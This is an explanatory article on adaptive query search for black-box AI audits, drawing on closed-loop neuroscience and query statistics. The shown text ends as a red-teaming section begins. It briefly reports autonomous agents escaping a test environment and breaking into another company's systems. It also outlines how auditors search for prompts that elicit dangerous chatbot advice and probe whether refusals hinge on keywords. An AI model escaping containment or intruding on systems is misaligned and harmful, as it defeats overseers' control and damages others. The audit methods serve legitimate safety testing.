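# Adaptive query search for auditing AI models without access to their weights

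## Testing an AI model through its answers alone

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria that the auditor states beforehand, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about its product. An outsider can do a black-box audit, in which the auditor sends the model inputs and reads the outputs but never sees the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the calculations that turn an input into an answer. Each input takes time or money, so the auditor must choose which to send. The auditor can write the full list before starting, or use earlier answers to choose what to send next, which is called adaptive search. Neuroscientists, security researchers and statisticians have each developed adaptive search methods for their own purposes, and an auditor can borrow from all of them.

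### Who audits, and with what access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relationship to the developer. An internal auditor works for the developer, an external auditor is an independent party the developer hires, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit, has no contract with the developer. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, distinguishes only between internal and external auditors. He bases the distinction on independence, since a product team that checks its own product is doing something closer to "evaluation". An external auditor is then anyone who examines a model without belonging to the company that built it. This broader definition is more useful for query methods, which work the same way whoever pays for the audit.

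An auditor with black-box access can send a model chosen inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or its gradients (which show how small changes to these numbers would shift the output). Most third-party evaluations today use this kind of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car. With access to the weights, the auditor could also inspect every component.

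Researchers disagree about whether queries alone are enough for a rigorous audit. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, for all parts of the input at once. Without them, the auditor has to try a change and see what happens, which uses up a query each time. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list the methods that need only queries: test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks developed on a different model and carried over, and automated searches that need no gradients. An auditor with the weights can also attack the activations, study the mechanisms inside the network, and fine-tune the model (train it further), which can bring out abilities it does not normally show.

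Sometimes an outsider gets less than black-box access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

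### What comes back from a query

A query is one input to the target model (the model under audit) and the model's answer. How much the auditor learns depends on the form of that answer. Some models return only a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Others return a score, which is more informative. Suppose an auditor trying to raise a comment's toxicity score rewords the comment, and the score rises from 0.31 to 0.44. The rewording evidently helped. A model that returned only labels might have answered "not toxic" both times, and the auditor would have learned almost nothing.

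A chatbot writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every candidate token. If the provider shares these probabilities, an auditor can use them to find near misses that don't appear in the text. An auditor who can get the probabilities for any text they choose can calculate in a single pass how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Otherwise the auditor has to ask the same question many times and count how often that answer appears.

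Commercial interfaces differ in whether they provide token probabilities. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained probabilities for the most likely first tokens from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other closed interfaces it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Even the two OpenAI models could not be used to score a text chosen by the auditor, so the study used a weaker yes-or-no test instead. Casper and colleagues, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), class token probabilities as "grey-box" access, one step above black-box, although an ordinary paying customer may have them.

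Many recent models also produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) distinguishes the internal reasoning, which the customer pays for, from the summary of it that the provider may return and from the final answer. The OpenAI models in that study never returned the raw reasoning, and the summary was often empty. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed interfaces and found that, as of March 2026, OpenAI and Google returned summaries while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned the raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access because it is text that the model writes. A summary is weaker evidence because the provider controls its content and it may not match the full reasoning.

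The query budget is the number of queries the auditor can afford or is allowed. It is separate from the depth of access, and Goyal and colleagues vary the two independently in their experiments. Prices and deadlines both limit the budget. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

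### A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 questions

A retailer's customer-service chatbot might give dangerous advice on 1 in 10,000 ordinary questions, such as telling a customer to clean a drain with bleach and vinegar together, which produces chlorine gas. Suppose an external auditor who does not know about the problem can send the chatbot 3,000 queries. This is the most that Goyal and colleagues allow their simulated auditor for each language model in a test of lie detection.

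The obvious plan is to draw 3,000 questions at random from the ones customers really ask. Each draw has a 0.9999 chance of getting a safe answer, and the draws are independent, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.26.$$

About three times in four, then, the auditor sees nothing wrong. An even chance of seeing one failure would take some 6,900 queries, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000, ten times the budget. (A clean run does put a ceiling on the failure rate, but not one low enough to rule out 1 in 10,000.)

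Customers together ask far more questions than testers do, so they are more likely to encounter a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses test results to forecast the expected number of failures, multiplying the number of questions by the failure rate. If the chatbot fails on one question in 10,000 and handles 50,000 a day, it gives dangerous advice about five times a day. The gap between testing and use is far larger for large language models. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in use.

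When a chatbot gives bad answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000, adaptive search can help only if some questions are more likely than others to produce them. The chatbot might fail every time on a few unusual questions about drains and answer everything else safely. An auditor who notices that its answers about drains are getting worse can then ask more questions on that subject. Alternatively, every question might have the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, because the chatbot picks its words partly at random. No method can then do better than random sampling, which has the same 26% chance of finding a bad answer in both cases.

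### The search loop

Going to look there is what adaptive search does. Its methods differ a great deal in detail but share one cycle:

1. Propose an input from the search space, the set of inputs that the method is able to produce.
2. Send it to the target model and record the answer.
3. Judge the answer. The judge is whatever turns an answer into a label or score: a person, a fixed rule or another AI model.
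4. Update whatever guides the proposals, which could be a ranking of promising inputs, a statistical model or a human tester's hunch.
5. Repeat until the auditor has found a failure, has measured the quantity of interest precisely enough or has spent the budget.

With the chatbot, the auditor might begin with 50 questions on 50 topics. None of the answers is dangerous, but the judge gives the one about limescale 4 out of 10 for danger because it recommends a strong acid without mentioning ventilation. The next 50 questions are all about acids, drains and bathrooms. Neurophysiologists call this kind of cycle a closed loop. *The iso-response method*, for example, describes feeding a recorded cell's response directly to the equipment that generates the next stimulus, whereas a conventional experiment uses a predefined set of stimuli.

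The judging step deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it determines what counts as a failure. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* gave every answer one of five labels: safe and coherent, harmful, non-refusal, gibberish, or a mixture of gibberish and harm. The study collected 9,000 answers per model, and the failure rate for the same answers depended on which labels it counted as failures. An auditor who chooses those labels only after seeing the answers can pick the ones that produce a preferred failure rate.

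In symbols, let $x_t$ be the input at step $t$ and $y_t$ the judged answer. An adaptive search is a rule $\pi$ that takes everything seen so far and returns the next input:

$$x_{t+1} = \pi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_t, y_t).$$

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) writes the rule in this form for scientific experiments in general and calls it a policy. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) defines an auditor's strategy in nearly the same way, but its rule picks a group of inputs to sample from.

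A fixed test set is the special case in which $\pi$ ignores the answers. The whole list $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ is chosen before the first query, so the hundredth question is the same whether the first 99 answers were harmless or alarming. The best possible adaptive rule can therefore never do worse on average than the best fixed list, a point that *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) makes about experiments. But nobody auditing a real model has the best possible rule, and a poor adaptive rule can do worse than a fixed list. Foster and colleagues give the example of cutting a line into three pieces, as equal as possible, by placing two cuts one after the other. A rule that chooses the best cut at each step without planning ahead puts the first cut in the middle and ends up with one half and two quarters. Planning both cuts in advance gives three thirds.

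### Three kinds of claim

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on how the queries were generated, and adaptive search limits them. Audit reports contain three kinds of claims, and good evidence for one kind can be useless for another.

An existence claim states that at least one input produces a given failure, such as a question that leads a chatbot to recommend mixing bleach and vinegar. One transcript proves the claim if the judge assessed the answer correctly, whether the auditor found the input through adaptive search or by luck. Anyone with access can send the question again, although a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random may need several attempts to repeat the mistake. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) relies on this kind of checking. Its AI auditor, using only queries, found flaws that the researchers had planted in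 medical prediction models in 96% of blinded runs, and further queries could test everything it reported. However, the flaws were large and of three kinds announced beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an auditor would miss a small flaw of an unannounced kind.

A rate claim states how often a failure occurs over a stated distribution of inputs, as in "the chatbot gives dangerous advice on 1 in 10,000 of the questions customers asked in June". Laws sometimes require rates of this kind. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools that report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Supporting a rate claim requires a sample with a known relation to the distribution in the claim. If an adaptive search finds 40 dangerous answers in 3,000 queries, the auditor cannot report a failure rate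 of 1.3%, because the search favored queries likely to produce failures. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that deliberately sampling hard cases cannot, without correction, reveal average performance. An auditor can sometimes make that correction, but only if they know how the sample was skewed.

Using the results to decide when to stop causes a related problem. A conventional significance test assumes that the tester fixed the number of queries in advance. An auditor who recalculates the test after every answer and keeps going for as long as it takes will eventually get a "significant" failure rate, even from a model that meets the standard.

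An absence claim states that no input in a stated set produces the failure, so a single failure refutes it. If the set is the 1,000 stock questions on the retailer's help page, the auditor's budget covers sending each question exactly three times. Sending each one once is enough if the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question. If its answers vary, even three tries per question are not conclusive, since Jones and colleagues found that prompts which are refused nearly every time can still produce useful instructions for making dangerous substances when repeated often enough. If the set is everything a customer could type, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ sequences of twenty words. The auditor cannot test them all and needs some other reason to believe that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Zhou and colleagues write that passing a targeted set of tests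 "does not certify" that a model is robust.

### Four traditions of adaptive search

Four research traditions have built working methods on the loop, each to optimise or measure a different quantity. Closed-loop neurophysiology, reviewed in DiMattina and Zhang's *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (2013), classically looks for the image or sound that makes a neuron fire fastest. Automated red teaming uses a program, often another language model, to write prompts that maximise the harm or rule-breaking a judge sees in the target's answers. Query-efficient attacks on classifiers look for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give the wrong label, and count every query used to find it. Active learning chooses the queries whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about a quantity, which in an audit might be a failure rate or, as in Hartmann,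 Pohlmann and colleagues' *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), the gap in a model's accuracy between two groups of people.

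## How neuroscientists search for the stimulus a neuron responds to most

A neuron in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, produces electrical pulses called spikes. It produces more of them per second when the animal sees certain things, such as an edge at a particular angle or, for neurons further along the visual pathway, a face. To find out what a given neuron responds to, a neurophysiologist places an electrode beside it, shows the animal a series of pictures and counts the spikes that follow each one. The experimenter can choose the pictures and measure the response but generally does not know the circuit that connects the eye to the neuron, which is much the same position as that of an auditor with black-box access.

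The number is noisy. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, write the response to a picture $x$ as

$$r = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f(x)$ is the neuron's average response to that picture and $\varepsilon$ is random variation from one showing to the next. Recording time is also short. Experimenters lose a recording more easily than they establish one, as Benda, Gollisch and colleagues (2007), in *From response to stimulus*, point out, and Wang and Ponce put a typical search at 1,000 to 3,000 pictures over 20 to 40 minutes. Against that stands the number of possible pictures. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, calculate that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, allows about $10^{3010}$ of them.

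### The optimal stimulus and other goals

DiMattina and Zhang define the optimal stimulus as the one that gives the highest average response:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

Here $X$ is the set of stimuli that the experimenter allows. Many neurons fire faster when a picture has higher contrast, whatever the picture shows. A search with no limit on contrast would mostly reveal this effect, so experimenters often restrict $X$ to stimuli with a fixed contrast or total energy. Similarly, if longer prompts always raise the judge's score, an auditor's search will return the longest prompt it can produce.

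A neuron may also have more than one best stimulus, although the definition suggests a single peak. If changing a picture in one direction lowers the response but changing it in another makes no difference, the best stimuli form a ridge. The experimenter also cannot prove that the best stimulus found is the best there is, since a stronger one might lie in a part of $X$ that was never searched.

In the iso-response method, experimenters look for all the stimuli that produce a chosen response $c$, rather than the stimulus that produces the largest response. Benda and colleagues show why this can be more revealing. One theory holds that an auditory neuron's firing rate in response to two simultaneous tones depends on the sum of their amplitudes. Another holds that it depends on the sum of their energies, which are proportional to the squares of the amplitudes. Under both theories, the response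 to either tone alone follows the same S-shaped curve as the volume rises. But the pairs of amplitudes that produce 150 spikes per second should lie on a straight line under the first theory and on an ellipse under the second. The measured pairs lay on an ellipse, consistent with the second theory.

DiMattina and Zhang's review covers three more goals. One is to find the mix of stimuli for which the neuron's responses carry the most information about the stimulus. The other two, model estimation and model comparison, involve mathematical models of the neuron. In model estimation, which statisticians call optimal experimental design, the experimenter has a formula with unknown parameters and picks the stimulus whose response should narrow them down the most. In model comparison, the experimenter has two or more rival formulas, and the best stimulus is one for which they predict different responses.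 With a good enough model, the experimenter can calculate the optimal stimulus and the iso-response sets instead of searching for them.

### Direct search: from ALOPEX to genetic algorithms

The oldest automated method, ALOPEX (short for "algorithm of pattern extraction"), dates from the 1970s, and its first subjects included neurons in the frog's visual system. It starts with a picture, makes each part slightly brighter or darker at random, and checks whether the neuron's firing rate rose or fell. Over repeated changes, it calculates how closely brightening each part correlates with a higher firing rate and adjusts the picture accordingly. If the neuron tends to fire more when the top left corner is brighter, ALOPEX brightens that corner in the next picture.

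ALOPEX thereby estimates the gradient that a researcher with full knowledge of the circuit could calculate. Because it changes all parts of the picture at once, each showing gives a little information about every part, but the noise makes many showings necessary. ALOPEX improves a single picture through small changes, so it can stop at a local maximum, where every small change weakens the response, even if a much stronger stimulus exists.

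Genetic algorithms reduce this risk by testing many stimuli in each generation. The experimenter starts with a varied set, and stimuli that draw more spikes are more likely to survive. The computer randomly combines features of the survivors, adds small random changes called mutations, and shows the resulting generation. DiMattina and Zhang describe how researchers used this method to study responses to three-dimensional shapes in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Most of the possible shapes had no effect on the neurons, but the algorithm found effective ones, and repeated runs gave consistent results. The survivors and their offspring also covered the range of shapes well enough for the researchers to fit models that predicted responses to other shapes.

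### XDream

A genetic algorithm that worked on raw pixels would spend nearly all its time on pictures that look like television static. Ponce and colleagues avoided this with XDream, which searches through the inputs of an image generator. The generator is a neural network, trained on more than a million photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, which they call an image code, into a picture. Any code produces a picture with some of the statistical properties of a photograph, and a small change to the code usually produces a small change to the picture.

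In their experiments with macaque monkeys, the loop ran as follows:

1. The generator turned 40 codes into pictures, which at the start looked like random grey textures.
2. The monkey looked at each picture for a tenth of a second while the electrode recorded the neuron.
3. The computer ranked the codes by the number of spikes.
4. It kept the ten best codes unchanged and made 30 new ones by recombining and mutating codes from the old generation, with codes that drew more spikes more likely to become parents.
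5. The cycle repeated for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

To propose new codes, the optimiser needs only the scores and not the neuron's gradient, so the method works on anything that accepts a picture and returns a number.

Responses to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments in the inferotemporal cortex. Responses to fixed reference pictures, shown throughout, stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active. In 24 of the experiments, the strongest response to an evolved picture was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one. In one experiment, a natural picture produced the stronger response. One recording site responded slightly more to photographs of a person who cared for the animals daily, wearing a mask and gown, than to any evolved picture.

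Nobody knows the true optimal stimulus of a monkey's neuron, so these experiments cannot show how close the search came to it. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, therefore replaced the neuron with single units in artificial image-recognition networks. They could show such a unit as many pictures as they liked, including all 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. One unit, in a network's output layer, detected goldfish. The best of 10,000 photographs drawn at random gave it an activation of 30.67, and the best photograph in the whole collection, which showed a goldfish, gave 40.55. XDream also used 10,000 images, in 500 generations of 20, and reached 72.42.

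Random sampling did badly here because its returns diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 photographs to 1.4 million raised the best activation by only a third. But the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adaptive search. XDream could also generate images that don't exist as photographs, which must account for some of the gap between 40.55 and 72.42. Isolating the value of learning from earlier answers requires comparing XDream with random sampling from the same generator.

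Xiao and Kreiman also repeated the search for each unit from ten different random starts. The final activations varied little, with a standard deviation below 10%, but the final pictures differed. For units in the later layers, a picture generated from the code halfway between those of two final pictures activated the unit less than either one. So a unit can have several separate sets of strong stimuli, and a single run will find only one of them. An auditor who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave has the same reason to repeat the search from a different starting point.

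### A better optimiser

DiMattina and Zhang complained in 2013 that nobody had compared the search algorithms on common test problems. Wang and Ponce later compared 12 of them, again using units in artificial networks as stand-ins for neurons. They gave every algorithm the same generator and 3,000 evaluations, and tested each at three levels of noise. The generator takes 4,096 numbers as input, so 3,000 evaluations were too few to change each number separately even once.

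The winner was CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Where a genetic algorithm keeps a population of codes, CMA-ES keeps a description of where good codes are likely to be. The description has three parts: a centre $m$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$, which determines the directions in which the search spreads out furthest. In each round the algorithm draws a batch of codes around the centre,

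$$z_i = m + \sigma \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C),$$

and the generator turns them into pictures. Once the responses are in, the algorithm ranks the codes and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones,

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i \, z_{(i)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the code with the strongest response, $z_{(2)}$ the next, and so on down to the $\mu$-th, with larger weights for higher ranks. It then adjusts the step size according to how far the centre has travelled in recent rounds. If successive moves point the same way, longer steps would get there sooner, and if they cancel out, the steps are too long. Last, it stretches $C$ along the directions that have brought improvement.

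Wang and Ponce scored each algorithm as a fraction of the highest activation that any algorithm achieved for the same unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.699, while random search, which sampled codes at random and kept the best, averaged 0.139. Both searches could generate the same images, but only CMA-ES used earlier activations to choose new codes, a comparison that the goldfish experiment lacked.

In a second set of simulations, CMA-ES reached activations 66% higher on average than the genetic algorithm from the original XDream. The advantage was 96% without noise and 46% at the highest noise level. Wang and Ponce then compared a faster variant of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm on real neurons in two monkeys. They excluded two of the 14 experiments, in which neither algorithm raised the firing rate. In the other 12, the CMA-ES variant's final activations were 44% higher than the genetic algorithm's,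 close to the 46% advantage in the noisiest simulations.

CMA-ES succeeded mainly because its search took large steps early on and smaller ones later. The codes grow longer as the search proceeds, so a step of the same length turns them through a smaller angle and changes the picture less. The covariance matrix $C$, which gives the algorithm its name, contributed little. In the standard version, $C$ changes at a rate proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions it hardly moves from its starting value during 3,000 evaluations. Wang and Ponce built the shrinking steps directly into a new algorithm. On noise-free units in a network's last layer, one version scored 0.865, against 0.733 for ordinary CMA-ES, but at the highest noise level the two were practically equal, at 0.316 and 0.319. A more refined optimiser would therefore probably not help an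 auditor much if the judge is noisy.

Researchers still use CMA-ES for this purpose, but it can only find images that the generator can produce. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) reports CMA-ES searches on the same neurons with two different generators. In the primary visual cortex, all ten searches succeeded with one generator and none with the other.

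### Searching a model of the neuron

All the methods so far show the animal every candidate picture. Researchers can instead use the recording time to build a surrogate, a model that imitates the neuron, and then search the surrogate. A surrogate takes almost no time to query, can be queried indefinitely without fatigue, and has gradients that researchers can calculate exactly.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) searched for the stimuli that neurons in mice respond to most, using a procedure they called an inception loop. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 natural photographs while recording more than 2,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Overnight, they trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response to a photograph. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they then started from a random image and adjusted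 it along the network's gradient to increase the predicted response until it stopped rising. Over the following days, they showed the resulting images to the same neurons.

This last step makes the result convincing because only the real neuron's response can confirm the network's prediction. A neural network may predict responses to photographs well and still be badly wrong about the strange images that an optimiser produces, because its training data included nothing like them. The optimisation even favours such errors, since it selects images with high predicted responses, including those whose responses the network greatly overestimates.

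Walker and Sinz compared the optimised images with several other images. These included the best image according to a simpler, linear model of each neuron, and the best Gabor patch, a blurred set of stripes that is the textbook ideal stimulus for V1. They also screened 5,000 new photographs for the best natural image, cropped to match the optimised image in size and position, and tested it uncropped too. All the images had the same contrast.

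| Rival image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly more to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from the linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images drew the stronger response in every comparison, although many of the individual differences were too small to be significant. The researchers had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well, so the method would presumably work less well on an arbitrary neuron. The optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas the standard textbook theory predicted stripes.

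Some later studies have used the surrogate both to search for stimuli and to check the results. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, ran 1.2 million photographs through surrogates of 643 neurons in monkeys. For each neuron, a language model read descriptions of the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest, and wrote a short hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. An image generator then made new pictures from that hypothesis. For 96.1% of the neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, pictures meant to activate the neuron produced predicted responses above the 95th percentile of those to photographs. These predictions came from the same surrogate that had picked out the photographs. The result is evidence that words can capture what the surrogate does, but if the surrogate is wrong about a neuron, the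 hypothesis will be wrong too, and the test will not reveal it.

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) designed images to activate chosen regions of the human brain, then scored them with a second model that had played no part in the design. For one region, the amygdala, they also showed images to new volunteers in a brain scanner, and the measured activity agreed with the predictions. A second model is a useful intermediate check because two different models are less likely to share an error, but they may still share one if both learned from the same recordings.

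Researchers can also build the surrogate during the search. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches for images that bring a person's EEG, the electrical activity measured on the scalp, close to a target pattern. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score of an untried image from the scores of similar images already tried, and these estimates guide the next round. However, much of the testing used a stand-in for the brain because collecting EEG in real time is slow and expensive.

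### Sentences that drive the language network

In this line of work, the experiment closest to auditing a language model tested people's responses to sentences. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used fMRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to study a set of connected regions that become active when someone reads or listens. These regions are mostly in the left half of the brain.

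Five people each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. To build a surrogate, the researchers fed the same sentences to GPT2-XL, an early language model, and took the activations from one of its middle layers. They fitted a linear formula that predicted the average brain response from those activations. For sentences not used in the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.38. Noise in the measurements limited any model to a correlation of about 0.56.

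They used the surrogate to rank 1.8 million sentences from existing text collections, then selected the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. The high group included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and the low group included "We were sitting on the couch." Three new volunteers read both groups mixed in with the original 1,000 sentences. Compared with the response to the original sentences, their response was 85.7% higher for the high group and 97.5% lower for the low group.

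The effect went in the same direction but was much smaller when four other people read the sentences in blocks of a single type. The first group of sentences raised the response by 12.9% and the second lowered it by 56.6%. With so few participants, the ordering of the groups is better established than the size of the differences. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the surrogate had merely learned the quirks of five particular brains, because it made correct predictions about people it had no data on.

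Tuckute and colleagues also tried writing new sentences by following the surrogate's gradient, as Walker and Sinz did with images. They started from a random sentence and changed it step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The sentences meant to raise the response raised it by 57% in two volunteers, but those meant to lower it did not work. The altered sentences often read like lists of unconnected words, whereas the surrogate had been trained only on real sentences. Ranking existing sentences was less ambitious, but it limited the search to sentences more like those the surrogate was trained on.

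### When different models fit the same answers

A surrogate can match every answer collected so far and still be wrong about how the target works. DiMattina and Zhang describe a form of this problem called continuous parameter confounding, in which a range of models fits the data equally well.

Take a very simple neuron model, in which a stimulus of strength $x$ passes through an input weight $w$, a response curve $g$ and an output weight $v$:

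$$r = v \, g(wx).$$

The experimenter wants to find $w$ and $v$. Suppose that for weak stimuli the response curve behaves like a power function, $g(u) \approx A u^{\alpha}$. Then

$$r \approx v A (wx)^{\alpha} = A \, (v w^{\alpha}) \, x^{\alpha}.$$

The weights now appear only in the combination $v w^{\alpha}$. All pairs $(v, w)$ with the same value of $v w^{\alpha}$ predict the same responses to weak stimuli, so those responses cannot distinguish between them.

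For example, let the response curve be $g(u) = u^2/(1+u^2)$, which is close to $u^2$ for small $u$ and levels off at 1 for large $u$. Model A has $w = 1$ and $v = 400$, and model B has $w = 2$ and $v = 100$, so both have $v w^2 = 400$. At $x = 0.1$, model A predicts 3.96 spikes per second and model B predicts 3.85. If spike counts vary as much as they typically do in such models, telling the two apart would take more than a thousand one-second showings. At $x = 2$, model A predicts 320 spikes per second and model B predicts 94, so one showing would be enough.

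Here the remedy is obvious, because only the strength of the stimulus can vary. It is harder to see in a larger network. DiMattina and Zhang simulated a neuron that receives inhibition from a neighbour, and found that random stimuli drove it through only a small part of its response curve, no matter how many features they varied. The parameter estimates from different random data sets were scattered along a line of values that fit equally well. Optimal experimental design produced stimuli with complex patterns that drove the neuron through its full range, and the estimates then matched the true values. According to Benda and colleagues, choosing stimuli adaptively speeds up estimation by a factor that grows with the number of parameters in the model.

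Sometimes the uncertainty concerns the form of the model as well as its parameters. For this case DiMattina and Zhang recommend two stages. The experimenter first chooses stimuli to estimate the parameters of each rival model. With the fitted models $f_1$ and $f_2$ in hand, they then look for the stimulus that maximises

$$[f_1(x) - f_2(x)]^2,$$

the squared difference between the predictions. In a simulated test the true neuron added its inputs together, while the rival model multiplied them. After the first stage, a standard statistical criterion picked the right model only about half the time. After 500 more stimuli chosen to separate the models, it was right in 24 of 25 runs. Using random stimuli in the second stage brought no improvement at all, and continuing with stimuli designed for estimation helped only moderately.

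This transfers easily to chatbots. Suppose an auditor has two surrogates for the retailer's chatbot, and both correctly predict that it refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas. One surrogate bases the prediction on the word "chlorine" and the other on the danger of the request. Thousands more ordinary customer questions might not distinguish them, since few customers mention chlorine. The auditor could distinguish them with a harmless question about chlorine levels in a swimming pool and a dangerous one that asks about mixing two cleaning products without using the word. The second question matters most to the audit because the chatbot will answer it if its refusal depends only on the word "chlorine".

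### From neurons to chatbots

Auditors can use the same basic procedure on a language model without changes, proposing inputs, scoring the answers and adjusting the next proposals. They can also test the surrogate's suggestions on the real target in the same way. Other parts of the method depend on features of images and neurons that language models lack.

Text is made of discrete units, so a word can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can. ALOPEX and CMA-ES both rely on small numerical changes, so they can search for text only if something converts numbers into sentences, as XDream's generator converts them into images. Genetic algorithms are easier to adapt to text, because a program can swap phrases between two prompts or replace a word at random. An auditor can also avoid the need for small changes by ranking a large set of existing sentences, as Tuckute and colleagues did.

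A neuron's spike count can serve directly as a score, but a chatbot returns text that a judge must turn into a number, and the search will favour any responses the judge mistakenly scores highly. An auditor may also want to search for more than one kind of failure, such as dangerous advice and leaked personal data. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record many neurons together, because a picture that strongly activates one neuron may have little effect on another. *Adaptive stimulus selection for optimizing neural population responses* presents *Adept*, a method that chooses photographs to maximise a combined score for the whole population. In monkeys, the photographs it chose produced average responses 20% larger than random photographs did. An auditor could likewise combine the scores for each kind of failure, or run a separate search for each. Separate searches take more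 queries, but a combined score may lead the search to settle on whichever failure is easier to produce.

Repeating an input, however, is much easier with a chatbot than with a neuron. The auditor can send the same prompt in a hundred fresh conversations, in parallel if the provider allows it, whereas a neuron's response to a picture can weaken with repeated showing and the recording may end at any moment. Averaging over repeats reduces noise, and noise lowered the score of every optimiser in Wang and Ponce's tests. But each repeat counts against the query budget. Cutting the noise from their highest level (0.5) to their middle level (0.2) takes about six repeats of every input, so an auditor with 3,000 queries could try only about 500 different prompts.

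Surrogates are harder for an auditor to train than the mouse experiments suggest. Walker and Sinz used 5,000 photographs, which already exceeds an auditor's query budget, and each photograph gave them the responses of some 2,000 neurons, all of which helped to train the shared part of the network. An auditor usually gets one score per query. Tuckute and colleagues managed with 1,000 sentences because GPT2-XL had already learned a great deal about language, so they only had to fit a linear formula. Their approach is more promising for an auditor, who could fit a simple formula that predicts the judge's score from an open language model's activations.

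Finding a neuron's strongest response also tells neuroscientists less than they once hoped. Benda and colleagues observed that searches for optimal stimuli had found strong ones but had had limited impact, perhaps because a neuron's strongest response does not necessarily reveal its role in processing information. This hardly matters for an existence claim, since one dangerous answer is enough, but it does matter for a rate claim. In the mouse experiments, Walker and Sinz needed 5,000 natural photographs to learn how rare strong responses were, because the optimised image alone could not show this. Only 1.6% of the photographs produced more than half the response that the optimised image did, and only 0.04% produced more than three quarters.

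## Automated red teaming: searching for prompts that bring out a failure

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The practice began in the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). *STAR* (2024) adopts a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes AI red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

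Elicitation means finding inputs that make a model show a specified behaviour. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats red teaming as the special case in which the behaviour is harmful. An auditor who tries to get dangerous cleaning advice out of the retailer's chatbot is red teaming. Checking whether the chatbot drops a correct answer as soon as a customer objects is elicitation in the wider sense. The same search methods work for both.

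### A language model in place of the image generator

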